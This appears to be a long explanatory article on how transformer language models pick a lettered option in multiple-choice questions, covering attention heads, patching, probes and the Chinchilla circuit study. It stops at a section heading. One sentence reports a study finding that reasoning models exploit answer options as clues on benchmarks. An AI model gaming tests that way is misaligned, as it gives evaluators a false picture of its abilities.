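# How language models choose among the options of a multiple-choice question

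## The task, the network and two accounts of how an option is chosen

Multiple-choice questions are among the most common tests for large language models, the programs that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. The model gets a question and a list of lettered options, and it answers with a letter. Benchmarks like MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, became a standard measure of new models largely because their answers are easy to mark. Since 2023, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a trained network compute, have studied how the network arrives at the letter, in models ranging from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla to Llama, Qwen, Olmo and Claude. The main open question is whether the network gives each option a score and outputs the letter of the best one, or finds a single answer and then looks up which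 letter stands next to it.

### One question, two jobs

Take a question that needs no outside knowledge:

```
The mug is green. What colour is the mug?
A. green
B. red
C. white
D. blue
Answer:
```

The prompt ends at the colon. A tester checks which letter the model ranks highest as the next piece of text. The correct answer here is A. Each option's letter is its *label*, the word beside it is the *option content*, and the colon, where the model makes its prediction, is the *final position*.

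To get this right, the model has to find the answer, green, which only takes copying a word from the first sentence. It also has to output the label that goes with green in this list. A model can fail at this second task even when it does the first perfectly. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built a set of questions of this kind, in which the prompt states an object's colour and then asks for it. Every model they tried named the right colour every time when it could answer in words. Some of those models did poorly when they had to give a letter, so their difficulty must have been with the format.

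Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, called the second job symbol binding. This report calls it *label binding*, which means linking an option's content to its label so that the model can give the right label. In their opening example, GPT-3 chose A for a question whose options were pizza, lollipop and French beans. When they reversed the list, so that French beans came first, it still chose A. To measure the problem, they gave a model each question with its options in every possible order (24 orders for four options) and computed the share of orders in which it picked the content it picked most often. A model that always picks the same content gets 100%, whether or not that content is right. The baseline for four options is 25%. GPT-2 scored close to 25%, and Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on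 program code, did far better. Robinson and colleagues thought code might help because programs are full of names that stand for other things, though a smaller model trained on code showed no such gain.

Before that, testers mostly used cloze scoring, which doesn't require label binding. They left the options out of the prompt, appended each candidate answer to the question in turn, and chose the one to which the model gave the highest probability, usually with a correction for length. Robinson and colleagues objected that this mixes up how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as English. A line from *Macbeth* can be the right answer to a question about Shakespeare and still get a low probability because its wording is odd. Cloze scoring also takes at least one run per candidate, and the model never has more than one candidate available at a time. With Codex, the lettered list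 brought accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, to 83.0%, against 65.6% for the best version of cloze scoring. With GPT-3, whose label binding was weak, the list did worse than cloze scoring, at 41.4% against 57.4%.

In more recent models, the better format also depends on the task. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. On MMLU the models averaged 63.6% with a lettered list and 40.1% with cloze scoring. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short scene, they averaged 34.4% with the list and 70.8% with cloze scoring. Lee and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference. A question that begins "which of the following" makes little sense without its list, whereas language models learn to continue scenes from the start.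 The models can evidently tell good continuations from bad ones, but their HellaSwag score with the list is not far above the 25% that guessing would give, so much of that ability is lost when they have to choose a letter. These accuracies can't show whether the loss happens in comparing the options or in binding the chosen option to its letter.

Listing the options also gives a model more information to use. According to *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, today's reasoning models are especially good at using the options as clues.

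In cloze scoring, the tester's script compares the candidates by collecting one number for each and taking the largest. With a lettered list, any such comparison must happen inside the network, and the format doesn't guarantee that it does.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

All the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and assigns each one a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the now usual way of picturing this. Each token position has a *residual stream*, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to:

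```
new vector = old vector
           + outputs of the attention heads
           + output of the MLP layer
```

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It can transform the information already at a position but can't bring in information from elsewhere in the prompt. *Attention heads* move information between positions. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), and Chinchilla has 5,120 (64 in each of 80 layers).

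A head at a given position computes the following:

```
query    q   = W_Q · (vector at this position)
key      k_i = W_K · (vector at position i)
score    s_i = (q · k_i) / √d
weight   w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)
output       = Σ_i w_i · (value at position i)
```

Training sets the matrices W_Q and W_K, and d is the number of entries in the query vector. The score is high when the query and a key point in similar directions. The fourth line is the *softmax*, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The value is another transformation of the vector at position i, and it determines what the head copies. A head can therefore attend to a token because of one property and copy another. For instance, it might attend to a token because of its place in the list and copy the fact that the token is the letter A.

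After the last layer, the model normalises the final position's vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives one output score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, the tester usually compares only the logits of the available labels and takes the label with the largest as the model's answer.

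The *causal mask* matters more for multiple choice than anything described so far. It limits the sums in a head to the current position and earlier ones, so information flows only forward through the prompt. In the example, the token "A" comes before "green", so replacing "green" with "purple" doesn't change the vectors at "A" in any layer. **A label token can't contain any information about the content that follows it.** If the model outputs "A" because the mug is green, a later position must have combined the label with the color.

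The network can do that in several ways. The residual stream at the token "green" can take in the label just before it, so that it carries both, and a head at the final position can then copy the label from there. Alternatively, a head at the final position can determine from the contents which option is right and use that information to attend to that option's label token. Later labels can also carry information about earlier options. The token "C" comes after the contents of A and B, so it can carry the information that one of them was right. The token "D" comes after the contents of all three other options, so it can carry the information that none of them was right and that D must therefore be the answer.

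Moving the question to the end of the prompt removes still more information from the option tokens. They then can't carry any signal about which option answers the question correctly, because the question hasn't appeared yet.

### What the measurements can show

*PatchLens* (2026) divides interpretability methods into observational techniques, which show what a model represents, and interventional techniques, which show what it uses. Studies of multiple choice use both, and much of the apparent disagreement between these studies arises because some claims rest on observation and others on intervention.

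The simplest quantity is a component's *direct effect*, meaning what a head or MLP layer adds to the output scores itself. The final vector is a sum of everything the components have written, so it is possible to take one component's output, multiply it by the unembedding matrix, and read off its contribution to each logit. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, did this for every head and MLP layer in Chinchilla:

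```
contribution of f = (1 / RMS) · W_U · f
```

Here f is the component's output, W_U the unembedding matrix, and RMS the size of the final vector, which they hold fixed to keep the sum exact. They then subtract the component's average contribution to the logits of A, B, C and D. Suppose a head adds 3.0 to the logit of A and 1.0 to each of the others. The average is 1.5, so its net effect on A is +1.5. A head that adds 3.0 to all four logits has a net effect of zero. It could still be what makes the model answer with a letter, but it does not help choose between the letters.

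Direct effects leave out everything that passes through later components. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that multiplying by the unembedding matrix can't measure these indirect effects, and that measuring them requires interventions. A head that computes which option is right and passes the result to other heads may have almost no direct effect. An earlier layer can also have a large direct effect that a later layer cancels. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, which compares the top heads by direct effect across prompt formats, acknowledges that its method has the same limitation. Two formats could share their final heads and differ in everything upstream.

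*Activation patching* is the standard intervention. Researchers run the model on the mug question with green at A. They then swap green and red, so that the answer is B, run the model again and save its internal vectors. Finally, they repeat the first run, but at one layer they replace the vector at the final position with the one saved from the second run. If the model now answers B, the vector at that layer already held enough information to determine the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues repeat this layer by layer, and then for single heads. The method needs two prompts that the model gets right and that have different answers.

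A common way to score a patch, which Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, use, is the share of the original behaviour that it restores:

```
faithfulness = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)
```

All three terms are logits of the label that is correct for the clean prompt, which supplies the saved vector. If that logit is 12 in the clean run, 4 in the corrupted run and 10 after the patch, faithfulness is (10 − 4)/(12 − 4), or 0.75. Faithfulness exceeds 1 when the patch raises the logit above its value in the clean run.

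Patching gives causal evidence, but the results are easy to misread. In the last layers, a patch just copies over a finished answer, so it is expected to succeed. In early layers, it may fail because later layers overwrite it. Patching one head can also fail because other heads compensate for the change. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) ran into this in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* and had to patch a set of heads together. Patching only the final position misses anything the model determined at earlier tokens. Swapping green and red between prompts moves the right answer both from first place to second and from label A to label B, so a successful patch could have transferred either the position or the label. Separating the two requires a pair of prompts in which the contents keep their order and the labels change.

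*Vocabulary projection*, or the logit lens, applies the network's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there. This gives a ranking of tokens at each layer, which can show at what depth "A" starts to rank above "B". But it only picks up information that is already in the form of output tokens. A vector that encodes "the first option" in some other form would look like noise. Wiegreffe and colleagues say that negative results in early layers are uninformative for this reason, and they use patching to compensate. Later versions try to correct for the difference in form. The tuned lens, for example, learns a separate translation for each layer, as *MicroLens* (2026) describes.

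A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the model's vectors. For a residual-stream vector r it computes

```
probability = σ(w · r + b)
```

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training picks w and b so that the output matches some property, such as "this option is the right one". If the probe does well on questions it hasn't encountered, the property is present in the vectors in an easily readable form. Whether the model makes any use of it is another matter, a caution that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) repeats for probes in general. The mug question shows how a probe can go wrong. Its right option is also the only one whose content appears in the question, so a probe for correctness might in fact be a probe for repetition. Wong and colleagues worried about exactly this with their own colour questions,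 and trained their probes on school science questions instead.

### Score and compare, or retrieve and label

The two accounts of the choice are easiest to tell apart as short programs. On the *score-and-compare* account, every option gets a number and the label goes with the highest:

```
for each option i:
    score[i] = fit(question, content[i])
return label of the option with the highest score
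```

On the *retrieve-and-label* account there is one answer first, and the label comes afterwards:

```
answer = solve(question, contents)
n = place in the list where answer stands
return label[n]
```

A third program is a sequential variant of the first. It keeps only the best option so far:

```
winner = first option
for each later option i, in order:
    if fit(question, content[i]) > fit(question, winner):
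        winner = i
return label of winner
```

A transformer doesn't literally run such a loop, because each layer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel. But the causal mask makes the variant natural. At the end of option B the network has only A and B available, so a record of the winner so far is about the most it could store there. If each update depends on the one before it, every step needs at least one more layer, and a network with 28 or more layers has enough for four options.

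If the network scores each option and compares the scores, there should be a graded signal on or just after the content of every option, including the losing ones. A tempting wrong answer should score higher than an absurd one. Researchers have looked for such signals, which they call correct-answer features. These are directions in a model's activations that are active on options the model treats as correct. Raising the signal on option C should push the output towards C, and lowering it on the right option should make the model choose the runner-up. The second prediction is a stricter test, because it requires the network to have kept a usable score for an option it was not going to choose. In the simplest version of the account, changing the content of one option also leaves the scores of the others unchanged.

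The retrieve-and-label account predicts an intermediate result that identifies the chosen option but doesn't yet include its label. This result could be the option's content or a position code, an internal signal for "the nth option in the list". If it is a position code, copying it from a prompt where the third option is right into a prompt with the labels Q, Z, R and X should make the model answer R, even though R never occurred in the first prompt. After retrieval, changing the signals on the other options should not change the answer. The account also allows for errors in which the network picks out the right content but outputs the wrong label.

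Under the sequential variant, tokens after the right option should carry a trace of it, which tokens before it can't. The first label is unusual because no earlier option could have won. The winner should be settled by the end of the last option, before the word "Answer" appears. Wong and colleagues suggest a "winner-so-far" signal because the first option looked different from the others in their data, though an option can be unusual simply because it comes first.

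The two accounts are more similar than the programs make them look. Finding the option that matches "green" requires some measure of match, which is a kind of score. A network could also score all four options, select a winner, and look up its label several layers later. It would then be doing comparison followed by retrieval, and evidence for either step alone would be correct but incomplete. Wong and colleagues argue for roughly this order, in which the network selects a winner before binding it to a label. It therefore helps to check which stage each experiment measured, and at which token and layer.

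### The same attention pattern from two different heads

Attention patterns, the weights a head gives to each token, are the most natural place to look for an answer, because they are easy to plot and some of the plots are very clear. In several models, correct-letter heads attend from the final position to the label of the correct option. A small calculation shows that such a head need not be comparing the options and picking the best.

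For example, a head at the final position might attend to one token per option, with scores of 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 and −1.0. If we ignore the rest of the prompt, the exponentials of these scores add up to about 10.51. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives weights of about 0.70, 0.16, 0.11 and 0.04, which add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding. The head puts most of its attention on option A.

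We can now build the scores in two ways, leaving out the scaling by √d. In the first head, each key is a single number that measures how well its option fits, and the query is 1 for every question. In the second head, each key encodes only its option's position in the list, with a 1 in that place and zeros elsewhere. The query is (2.0, 0.5, 0.1, −1.0), which gives the first position the highest score.

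| Option | Key in the first head | Key in the second head | Score in both | Weight in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. green | 2.0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 0.70 |
| B. red | 0.5 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| C. white | 0.1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| D. blue | −1.0 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | −1.0 | 0.04 |

The two heads have identical attention patterns. In the first, the softmax compares the options, because the scores it receives measure how good each option is. In the second, an earlier part of the network has already put most of the weight on the first position, and the head only looks up the token there. Either head can produce a peaked pattern and a clear runner-up, so neither feature distinguishes them.

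The location of the attention peak narrows things down a little. The causal mask keeps a label token from carrying the correctness of its own content, so the first head would have to attend to the end of each option, where the content is available. A peak on the label tokens looks more like a lookup, but Lieberum and colleagues describe an exception in a footnote. Suppose a label gets no attention if the right answer has already appeared, and otherwise gets a score that grows with the number of wrong answers before it. If C is right, label D drops out, and labels A, B and C have zero, one and two wrong answers before them. If the score rises steeply enough, nearly all the attention goes to C. If A is right, all the later labels drop out and only A is left. The head therefore finds the right letter every time, even though it attends to labels and its query never changes. This is a version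 of the sequential idea in which the running record is stored at the labels.

These cases differ in where the scores come from, and patching can test that. If we take the query from a prompt where option C is correct and insert it into the run where option A is correct, the first head's attention stays on A, because its query is the same in both prompts. The second head's attention moves to C. Exchanging the keys of two options tests how the keys contribute to the scores.

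Sen Sharma and colleagues did both in a related setting. They studied heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that pick items out of a list, following instructions such as finding the fruit. When they took a head's query from a prompt about fruit and inserted it into a prompt about vehicles, the head's attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit. When they also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the attention followed the fruit's key to the unrelated item, and the model ranked that item highest in 432 of 552 test cases. In these heads, the query carries what to look for and the keys carry what each item is, so the matching happens in the head itself, which fits neither column of the table. The mug question could work that way too, with "green" in the query and the colours in the keys.

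Real heads can also mix all of these. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) break a head's score into a sum of products, each between a query-side feature and a key-side feature. They often find several independent products contributing to one score. They add that these products explain the score at one position but not, by themselves, the attention weight, which also depends on the scores at every other position.

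Lieberum and colleagues use a coarser split that fits the present question closely. They write each query as its average over many prompts plus a deviation, and do the same for the keys at the label tokens. The score then has four parts:

```
q · k = q_mean · k_mean + q_dev · k_mean
      + q_mean · k_dev  + q_dev · k_dev
```

The first two parts are the same for every label, so they can't favour one label over another. Adding the same number to all scores leaves the softmax weights unchanged. The third part combines a constant query with keys that vary, as in the first head. If it is larger for the right label, whichever label that is, the keys carry information about correctness. If it is always larger for A, the head is just biased towards A. The fourth part needs a query that changes with the answer, as in the second head.

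A large fourth part would mean that the constant query isn't the whole explanation. It wouldn't show how the changing query came to favour one option, or what that query contains. It could contain a place in the list, the identity of a letter or the content of the answer. The second head's query is itself a list of four graded numbers, which an earlier part of the network may well have produced by scoring the options.

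## Attention heads that look up the correct letter in Chinchilla

Research on this mechanism began in July 2023, when Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Until then, researchers had mostly traced circuits, the sets of components that together produce one behaviour, in much smaller models, such as a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The team wanted to know whether the same methods would work on a model about 600 times that size. They picked multiple choice because part of the task is mechanical, as the model still has to find the right letter once it has an answer. They did not study how the model recalls the facts that make an option right, leaving that to later research. Their results are therefore mostly about label binding, and cover the choice between options only where it feeds into the letter lookup.

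### Three sizes of the same model

The team first compared three models from the Chinchilla family on MMLU, with five worked examples in each prompt. They scored each model once by its choice of letter and once by its choice of answer text.

| Model | Accuracy by label | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

Guessing gives 25%. The 7B model does seven points better than that when scored on the option text, and no better than chance when scored on the letter. Such a small gap is weak evidence for a separate failure in label binding, so the team also built a task that needs no knowledge. A typical question asks which option corresponds to "concent" and offers the word fragments "concent", "confir", "rout" and "cand". The model only has to find the identical string and give its letter.

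Only the 70B model beat chance on this task. The smaller models' average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the right letter, was ln 4, or about 1.39. A model that gives each of the four letters a probability of 25% has the same loss. So the smaller models had learned to answer with A, B, C or D, but not how to choose the correct letter.

Size itself was probably not the obstacle. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, and much smaller models have since learned the format. Llama 3.2 3B gets every question right on a similar matching task in the LessWrong post *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*. *Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B gets 73% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, when scored by label and 40% when scored by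 text.

### The 45 components nearest the output

To find the circuit, Lieberum and colleagues took six MMLU topics on which the 70B model did especially well and dropped the worked examples. The prompts had labels in brackets, like (A), and ended with "Answer: (". Without the open bracket, the model spreads its probability over several tokens for the same letter, such as "A" with and without a space in front, which makes a study of single output tokens hard to interpret.

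The team computed the net direct effect of each of Chinchilla's 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers on the correct letter. This is the component's contribution to that letter's logit minus its average contribution to the logits of A, B, C and D. Subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary would also have credited components that only lower the logits of other words, and the team found several of these early in the project.

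Over 128 prompts, 45 components supplied 80% of all the positive direct effect. They were 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers, less than 1% of the network's components. (Some components consistently push against the right letter, and the 80% leaves them out.)

Because later layers can cancel a direct effect, the team also patched all 45 components at once, replacing their outputs with those from a prompt with a different correct letter. The model then mostly gave that prompt's correct letter, and the patch recovered most of the accuracy and loss of a normal run. This is good evidence that the answer passes through these components, but it doesn't show where the answer comes from.

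The results were much less clear when they patched the components one at a time. The two components with the largest direct effects had far smaller total effects. One head in layer 30 had a median total effect of zero, yet changed the result noticeably on some prompts. The strangest results came from prompts where B was correct, on which almost all 45 components had a negative total effect. This means that inserting a component's output from a prompt whose answer was B lowered B's score relative to the other letters.

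Lieberum and colleagues had no explanation for this. One possible explanation is backup behaviour, already described in GPT-2, in which other components compensate for a patch. Later layers might also weaken logits that are too strong, or mixing activations from two prompts might have side effects. Backup doesn't quite fit the B prompts, because full compensation would bring the effect to zero, and later components would have to overcorrect to make it negative. The team did not drop any of the 45 for having a low total effect. The evidence for the list therefore comes from direct effects and the joint patch, and the importance of any single member is less certain.

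Most of the 13 MLP layers strongly promote one or two letters when those letters are correct, but have little effect on the others or even suppress them. The team treated each MLP layer as a single unit, so they couldn't tell which neurons in it were responsible.

### Four kinds of head

To see what the 32 heads were doing, the team looked at where each one attends from the final position. They multiplied the attention weight on each token by the length of that token's value vector, because a head can put most of its attention on a token and still copy almost nothing from it. The heads fell roughly into four groups, though the boundaries weren't sharp and a few heads didn't fit any group.

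*Correct-letter heads* attend to the label of the correct option and raise that letter's logit. One of them, L40 H62 (head 62 in layer 40), has the largest direct effect of any head in the network. *Single-letter heads* mostly attend to one particular letter. *Uniform heads* spread their attention roughly evenly over all four labels. *Amplification heads* are late in the network. They attend to the last few tokens of the prompt and probably strengthen an answer that is already there.

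A single-letter head can't find the right answer by itself. Its attention doesn't seem to depend on which option is correct, and no label token except D can contain information about whether its own option is right. Several such heads could still identify the correct letter together, and the team left this possibility open. In his LessWrong post about the paper, Neel Nanda, one of its authors, mentions a head that attends to B if B is correct. In the comments, a member of the team describes a hunch that some of these specialised heads are rudimentary correct-letter heads, but they never looked into it.

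The uniform heads are also puzzling, because a head that attended to all labels equally and copied each letter with equal strength would have no net effect. These heads are on the list, so they must differ from that in some way.

In Chinchilla, the heads that write the correct letter attend to the labels themselves. This surprised the team, who had thought it plausible that each label would be carried forward to the content after it, so that a later head could find the right content and copy the letter from there. Induction heads work in a similar way, continuing a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. Because of the causal mask, nothing at label C can reflect whether the text after it is right. This suggests that the answer has already been determined by this point and the head only retrieves its letter.

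Similar kinds of head appear in other models. The LessWrong post on correct-answer features reports a repeat of the direct-effect search on three Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The search found correct-label heads, single-answer heads, constant heads and late heads. It also found heads that attend to the newline after the correct option, which have no obvious counterpart among the four groups in Chinchilla and look more like the heads that come before the letter lookup.

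### From the right content to the right letter

Lieberum and colleagues put the pieces together into a proposed circuit, which runs roughly like this:

```
last tokens of the right option's content
      ↓   content-gatherer heads (L24 H18)
final position: information about which option is right
      ↓   shapes the query
correct-letter heads (L40 H62)
      ↑   copy the letter's identity, which MLP layers
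      ↑   have strengthened at the label tokens
      ↓
amplification heads → output score of the letter
```

The evidence is strongest for the step from the content-gatherer heads to the correct-letter heads. The team tested this step with path patching, which replaces only what one component sends to another. For each earlier component, they replaced its contribution to the correct-letter heads' queries with its contribution from a prompt that had a different answer, then checked whether the correct-letter heads' attention moved to the new answer's label. Six earlier heads had the strongest effects, and L24 H18 was the most consistent.

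Three of the six, L19 H51, L24 H18 and L26 H20, are *content-gatherer heads*, which attend from the final position to the last tokens of the correct option's content. The other three attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt, and the team speculates that they clean up or strengthen the output of the first three. L24 H18, which stood out earlier, has a small direct effect because it writes little about the letter itself, and a very large total effect because the correct-letter heads depend on its output.

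In this two-step lookup, one head finds the right content, and a later head uses the result to find the right label. The first step bears on whether the model compares or retrieves, because something must make a content-gatherer head attend to the right option. The team suggested that the head's query might contain a compressed version of the question, while the last token of each option contains a summary of that option, and that the head attends to the option that best matches the question. If so, the options would compete in L24 H18, with four match scores going into one softmax.

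But they had no evidence for this beyond the attention patterns. Sometimes a content-gatherer head splits its attention between the ends of two options, which they took as a sign that the model was uncertain. The same split would appear if the option tokens already carried information about which option is correct, or if an earlier layer had already partly determined the answer at the final position. They split queries and keys into parts only for the correct-letter heads, so they couldn't tell these possibilities apart for the content gatherers.

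In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied heads of this type much more closely in Llama-3, Qwen3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. They gave the models factual questions together with a passage arguing for a wrong option, and searched for the components through which the passage changes the answer. In each model, one or a few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect. These heads attend from the final position mainly to the newline at the end of an option, and copy a signal that identifies the option. In one version of the experiment, where the passage never named the wrong answer, the researchers restored only how head L17 H24 in Llama-3 8B divided its attention among the options. The right answer regained 62% of the probability it had lost. Restoring the head's entire output brought back 67%, so almost all of the head's influence comes from where it attends.

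Sun and colleagues consider their heads closer to the content gatherers than to the correct-letter heads, and they found that a single direction in the keys largely controls which option wins. In these models, then, the option tokens carry part of the signal, along with a code for which option they belong to. Lieberum and colleagues had expected a similar arrangement but didn't find it among Chinchilla's output heads. Since the labels in these experiments always ran from A to D, the code could stand for the letter or for the place in the list. These results don't prove that Chinchilla's content gatherers work the same way, but they give us less reason to assume that those heads only match a question against neutral summaries.

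When a correct-letter head attends to label C, it also has to copy the information that this token is a C. Lieberum and colleagues calculated what each head would add to the logits if it put all its attention on one label, using the residual stream at that label after each layer. The boost to the matching letter grew steadily with depth. Nearly all of the growth came from MLP layers, mostly after layer 15, though the first attention layer may also have contributed.

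The researchers call these layers "symbol binding MLPs", but the name is a little misleading. The layers work at the label token, before the option's content appears, so they can't bind the letter to it. They do the same thing whichever option is correct, providing a clearer representation of the letter for a later head to copy. Different correct-letter heads also rely on different MLP layers, so they don't all read the letter from the same directions in the residual stream. This evidence comes from a calculation on stored activations, and the researchers didn't remove the layers to test whether the heads would then give wrong letters.

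The last step, through the amplification heads, is a guess based on those heads' attention patterns and late position. Lieberum and colleagues note that they haven't validated every part of the diagram. They found that largely the same components, including the same correct-letter heads, are involved in answering the token-matching questions. This makes the circuit less likely to depend on something peculiar to the six MMLU topics.

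### What the correct-letter heads match

The previous section described two heads with identical attention patterns, one that reads a correctness score from the keys and one whose query already contains the answer's position in the list. The team split queries and keys into averages and deviations to find out which kind the correct-letter heads are.

The analysis used 1,024 prompts, 256 for each correct letter. It split the queries and keys into their averages and the deviations from those averages, then computed the four resulting parts of the attention score at the label tokens. If the keys alone marked the correct label, the product of the average query and the key deviations would have singled it out, but it didn't in any of the correct-letter heads. Only the product of the query deviations and the key deviations did, so the query has to change with the answer.

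This is evidence against the heads using a generic query for whichever label is correct. The average query may still be useful, because these heads give almost no attention to tokens other than labels. The team suspects that this constant part of the query selects labels in general, and that the part that changes selects a particular label.

By the time L40 H62 runs, halfway up the network, the final position therefore already contains information about which option to choose. If the model compares the options, most of that comparison must have happened earlier. The result covers only the keys at the label tokens, in one group of heads, so it doesn't exclude correctness signals on the option contents, which later studies looked for in other models.

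To work out what the two deviations contain, the team applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the heads' queries and keys. Queries and keys in Chinchilla have 128 dimensions, but the team kept only the top three directions, which capture about 65–80% of the variation. Patching in attention patterns computed from these three directions alone had the same effect on the model as using the full vectors, so the heads hardly use the other directions for this task.

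Three dimensions are a natural fit for four labels because four points can all be equally far from each other in three dimensions, but not in two. In L40 H62, the keys of the four labels form tight clusters arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries point towards the cluster of the right letter, but with much more scatter than the keys. The team speculates that the keys are the same whatever the answer is, and that the scatter in the queries reflects the model's uncertainty.

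In an idealised example, the four labels' directions point to the corners of a perfect tetrahedron, so each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/3 with the other three. Suppose the vectors are long enough to multiply these numbers by 6. A query that points exactly at C then gives scores of 6 for C and −2 for each of the others, and C gets 99.9% of the attention among the labels. A query that is the average of the B and C directions gives scores of 2 for B and C and −2 for A and D, so B and C each get 49% of the attention. Uncertainty about the answer can therefore carry over from the query to the output, which can include a runner-up even though the head hasn't compared the options.

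The team summed up the head's work as a short program. Rewritten in plain terms, it is:

```
keys    = place in the list of each label
query   = place in the list of the right answer
target  = the label whose key best matches the query
letter  = the identity of the token at the target
raise the output score of that letter
```

This is almost exactly the second half of the retrieve-and-label program, but it leaves out the first half, which is how the place of the right answer gets into the query. The program also turns a graded preference into a single choice, so it would lose the 49–49 split in the example. Lieberum and colleagues instead questioned whether "place in the list" is the right name for what the heads match.

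### The second item and the line labelled B

In an ordinary multiple-choice question, the second option is always labelled B, so a head could rely on either the position or the letter and behave the same way. To distinguish the two, the team replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, with random capitals in alphabetical order such as M, N, O and P, or with the numbers 1 to 4. In other versions of the prompts, they kept the letters and changed the punctuation between the options, or removed the opening line about a knowledgeable AI.

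For each version of the prompt, the researchers kept the three directions they had found on normal prompts and tested whether attention computed from those directions could still carry an answer from one prompt to another. If the directions encode only an option's place in the list, changing the labels shouldn't affect the result. The researchers didn't compress the values in this test, because the values encode the letter itself, and a compression fitted to the letters A to D fails on other labels.

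Changing the punctuation or removing the opening line made no significant difference. When the options were labelled with random capitals, the three directions recovered a third to a half of the loss. So part of what they encode generalises to letters in unfamiliar places, which a feature for "labelled B" alone couldn't do. But a good part of the effect is specific to A, B, C and D.

Chinchilla did badly when the options were labelled with numbers, even without any patching, and the correct-letter heads didn't seem to contribute. The values at the number tokens seemed fine, but the heads barely attended to them. The failure was in the matching, and the copying might have worked if the heads had found the right token. This comparison is rougher than the one with letters because the numbers needed a different prompt format and the team had to add up the probabilities of several ways to write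 each number.

The geometry of the keys and queries better shows what goes wrong. With new labels, the key deviations point in nearly the same directions as before, and the query deviations point in broadly similar ones (their cosine similarity with the original clusters is mostly above 0.6, where 1 means the same direction). Their length along those directions changes most. With altered punctuation or without the opening line, the vectors are about as far from the average as they normally are. They are closer to it with numbers or random letters, even when the letters are in alphabetical order.

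Shorter queries and keys can weaken the lookup considerably, because each attention score is proportional to the product of their lengths. In the tetrahedron example, if the query and the keys both shrink to half their length, the scores fall to a quarter. The right label then gets a score of 1.5 and the others get −0.5, and after the softmax the right label's share of the attention drops from 99.9% to 71%. The head still attends mostly to the right label, but it now copies a substantial amount of the wrong letters too. A feature that only partly generalises can therefore make the lookup too weak to determine the answer.

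The team also considered a simpler explanation, that the query selects the token at a fixed position in the prompt, such as the 110th. They largely ruled this out because the prompts in their patching experiments had different lengths. The labels were therefore at different token positions, yet the patched attention still worked.

In replies under Nanda's post, the team suggests that we should expect the network to mix place and letter like this. A model can use "nth item in the list", "labelled A" and "has two incorrect answers before it" at the same time. If the second option always has the label B in the training data, nothing pushes the model to represent place and letter separately. Training on random labels might give a cleaner result. By this explanation, "nth item" is one of the features the head matches, and the experiments with random letters measure how well that feature works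 without the others. Later work on position codes used other interventions to separate the choice of a place from the choice of a letter.

### Labels that might record earlier options

Unlike the other two features, "has two incorrect answers before it" depends on the content of the earlier options. Lieberum and colleagues raise it when discussing L30 H45, a head they put in a miscellaneous group. The head's attention pattern looks like some variant of the scheme described in the previous section, where the attention a label gets depends on whether the options before it are correct. A head like that doesn't need to receive the answer from a content gatherer.

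The split of queries and keys isn't evidence against this, since the team applied it to the correct-letter heads and L30 H45 isn't one of them. In principle, both mechanisms could operate at the same time, with one looking up the position of an answer the network has already found and the other reading a running record from the labels.

The running record is still an interpretation of one head's attention pattern. An obvious test would be to replace the keys at the labels with those from a prompt that has a different right answer, keep the head's query the same, and see whether its attention shifts to match. Outside researchers can't do this on Chinchilla because Google DeepMind never released the model. Wiegreffe and colleagues list this among the Chinchilla study's limits, along with its reliance on a single benchmark, and ran their own experiments on open models.

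## How the answer letter takes shape from layer to layer

Wiegreffe and colleagues ran their experiments on the open models Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct. The Chinchilla study started with the components nearest the output and worked backwards, but this team went through each network layer by layer at the final position to find the depth at which the answer arrives there and the depth at which it turns into a letter. In Olmo, the model they describe in most detail, these depths differ.

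### One question in twelve versions

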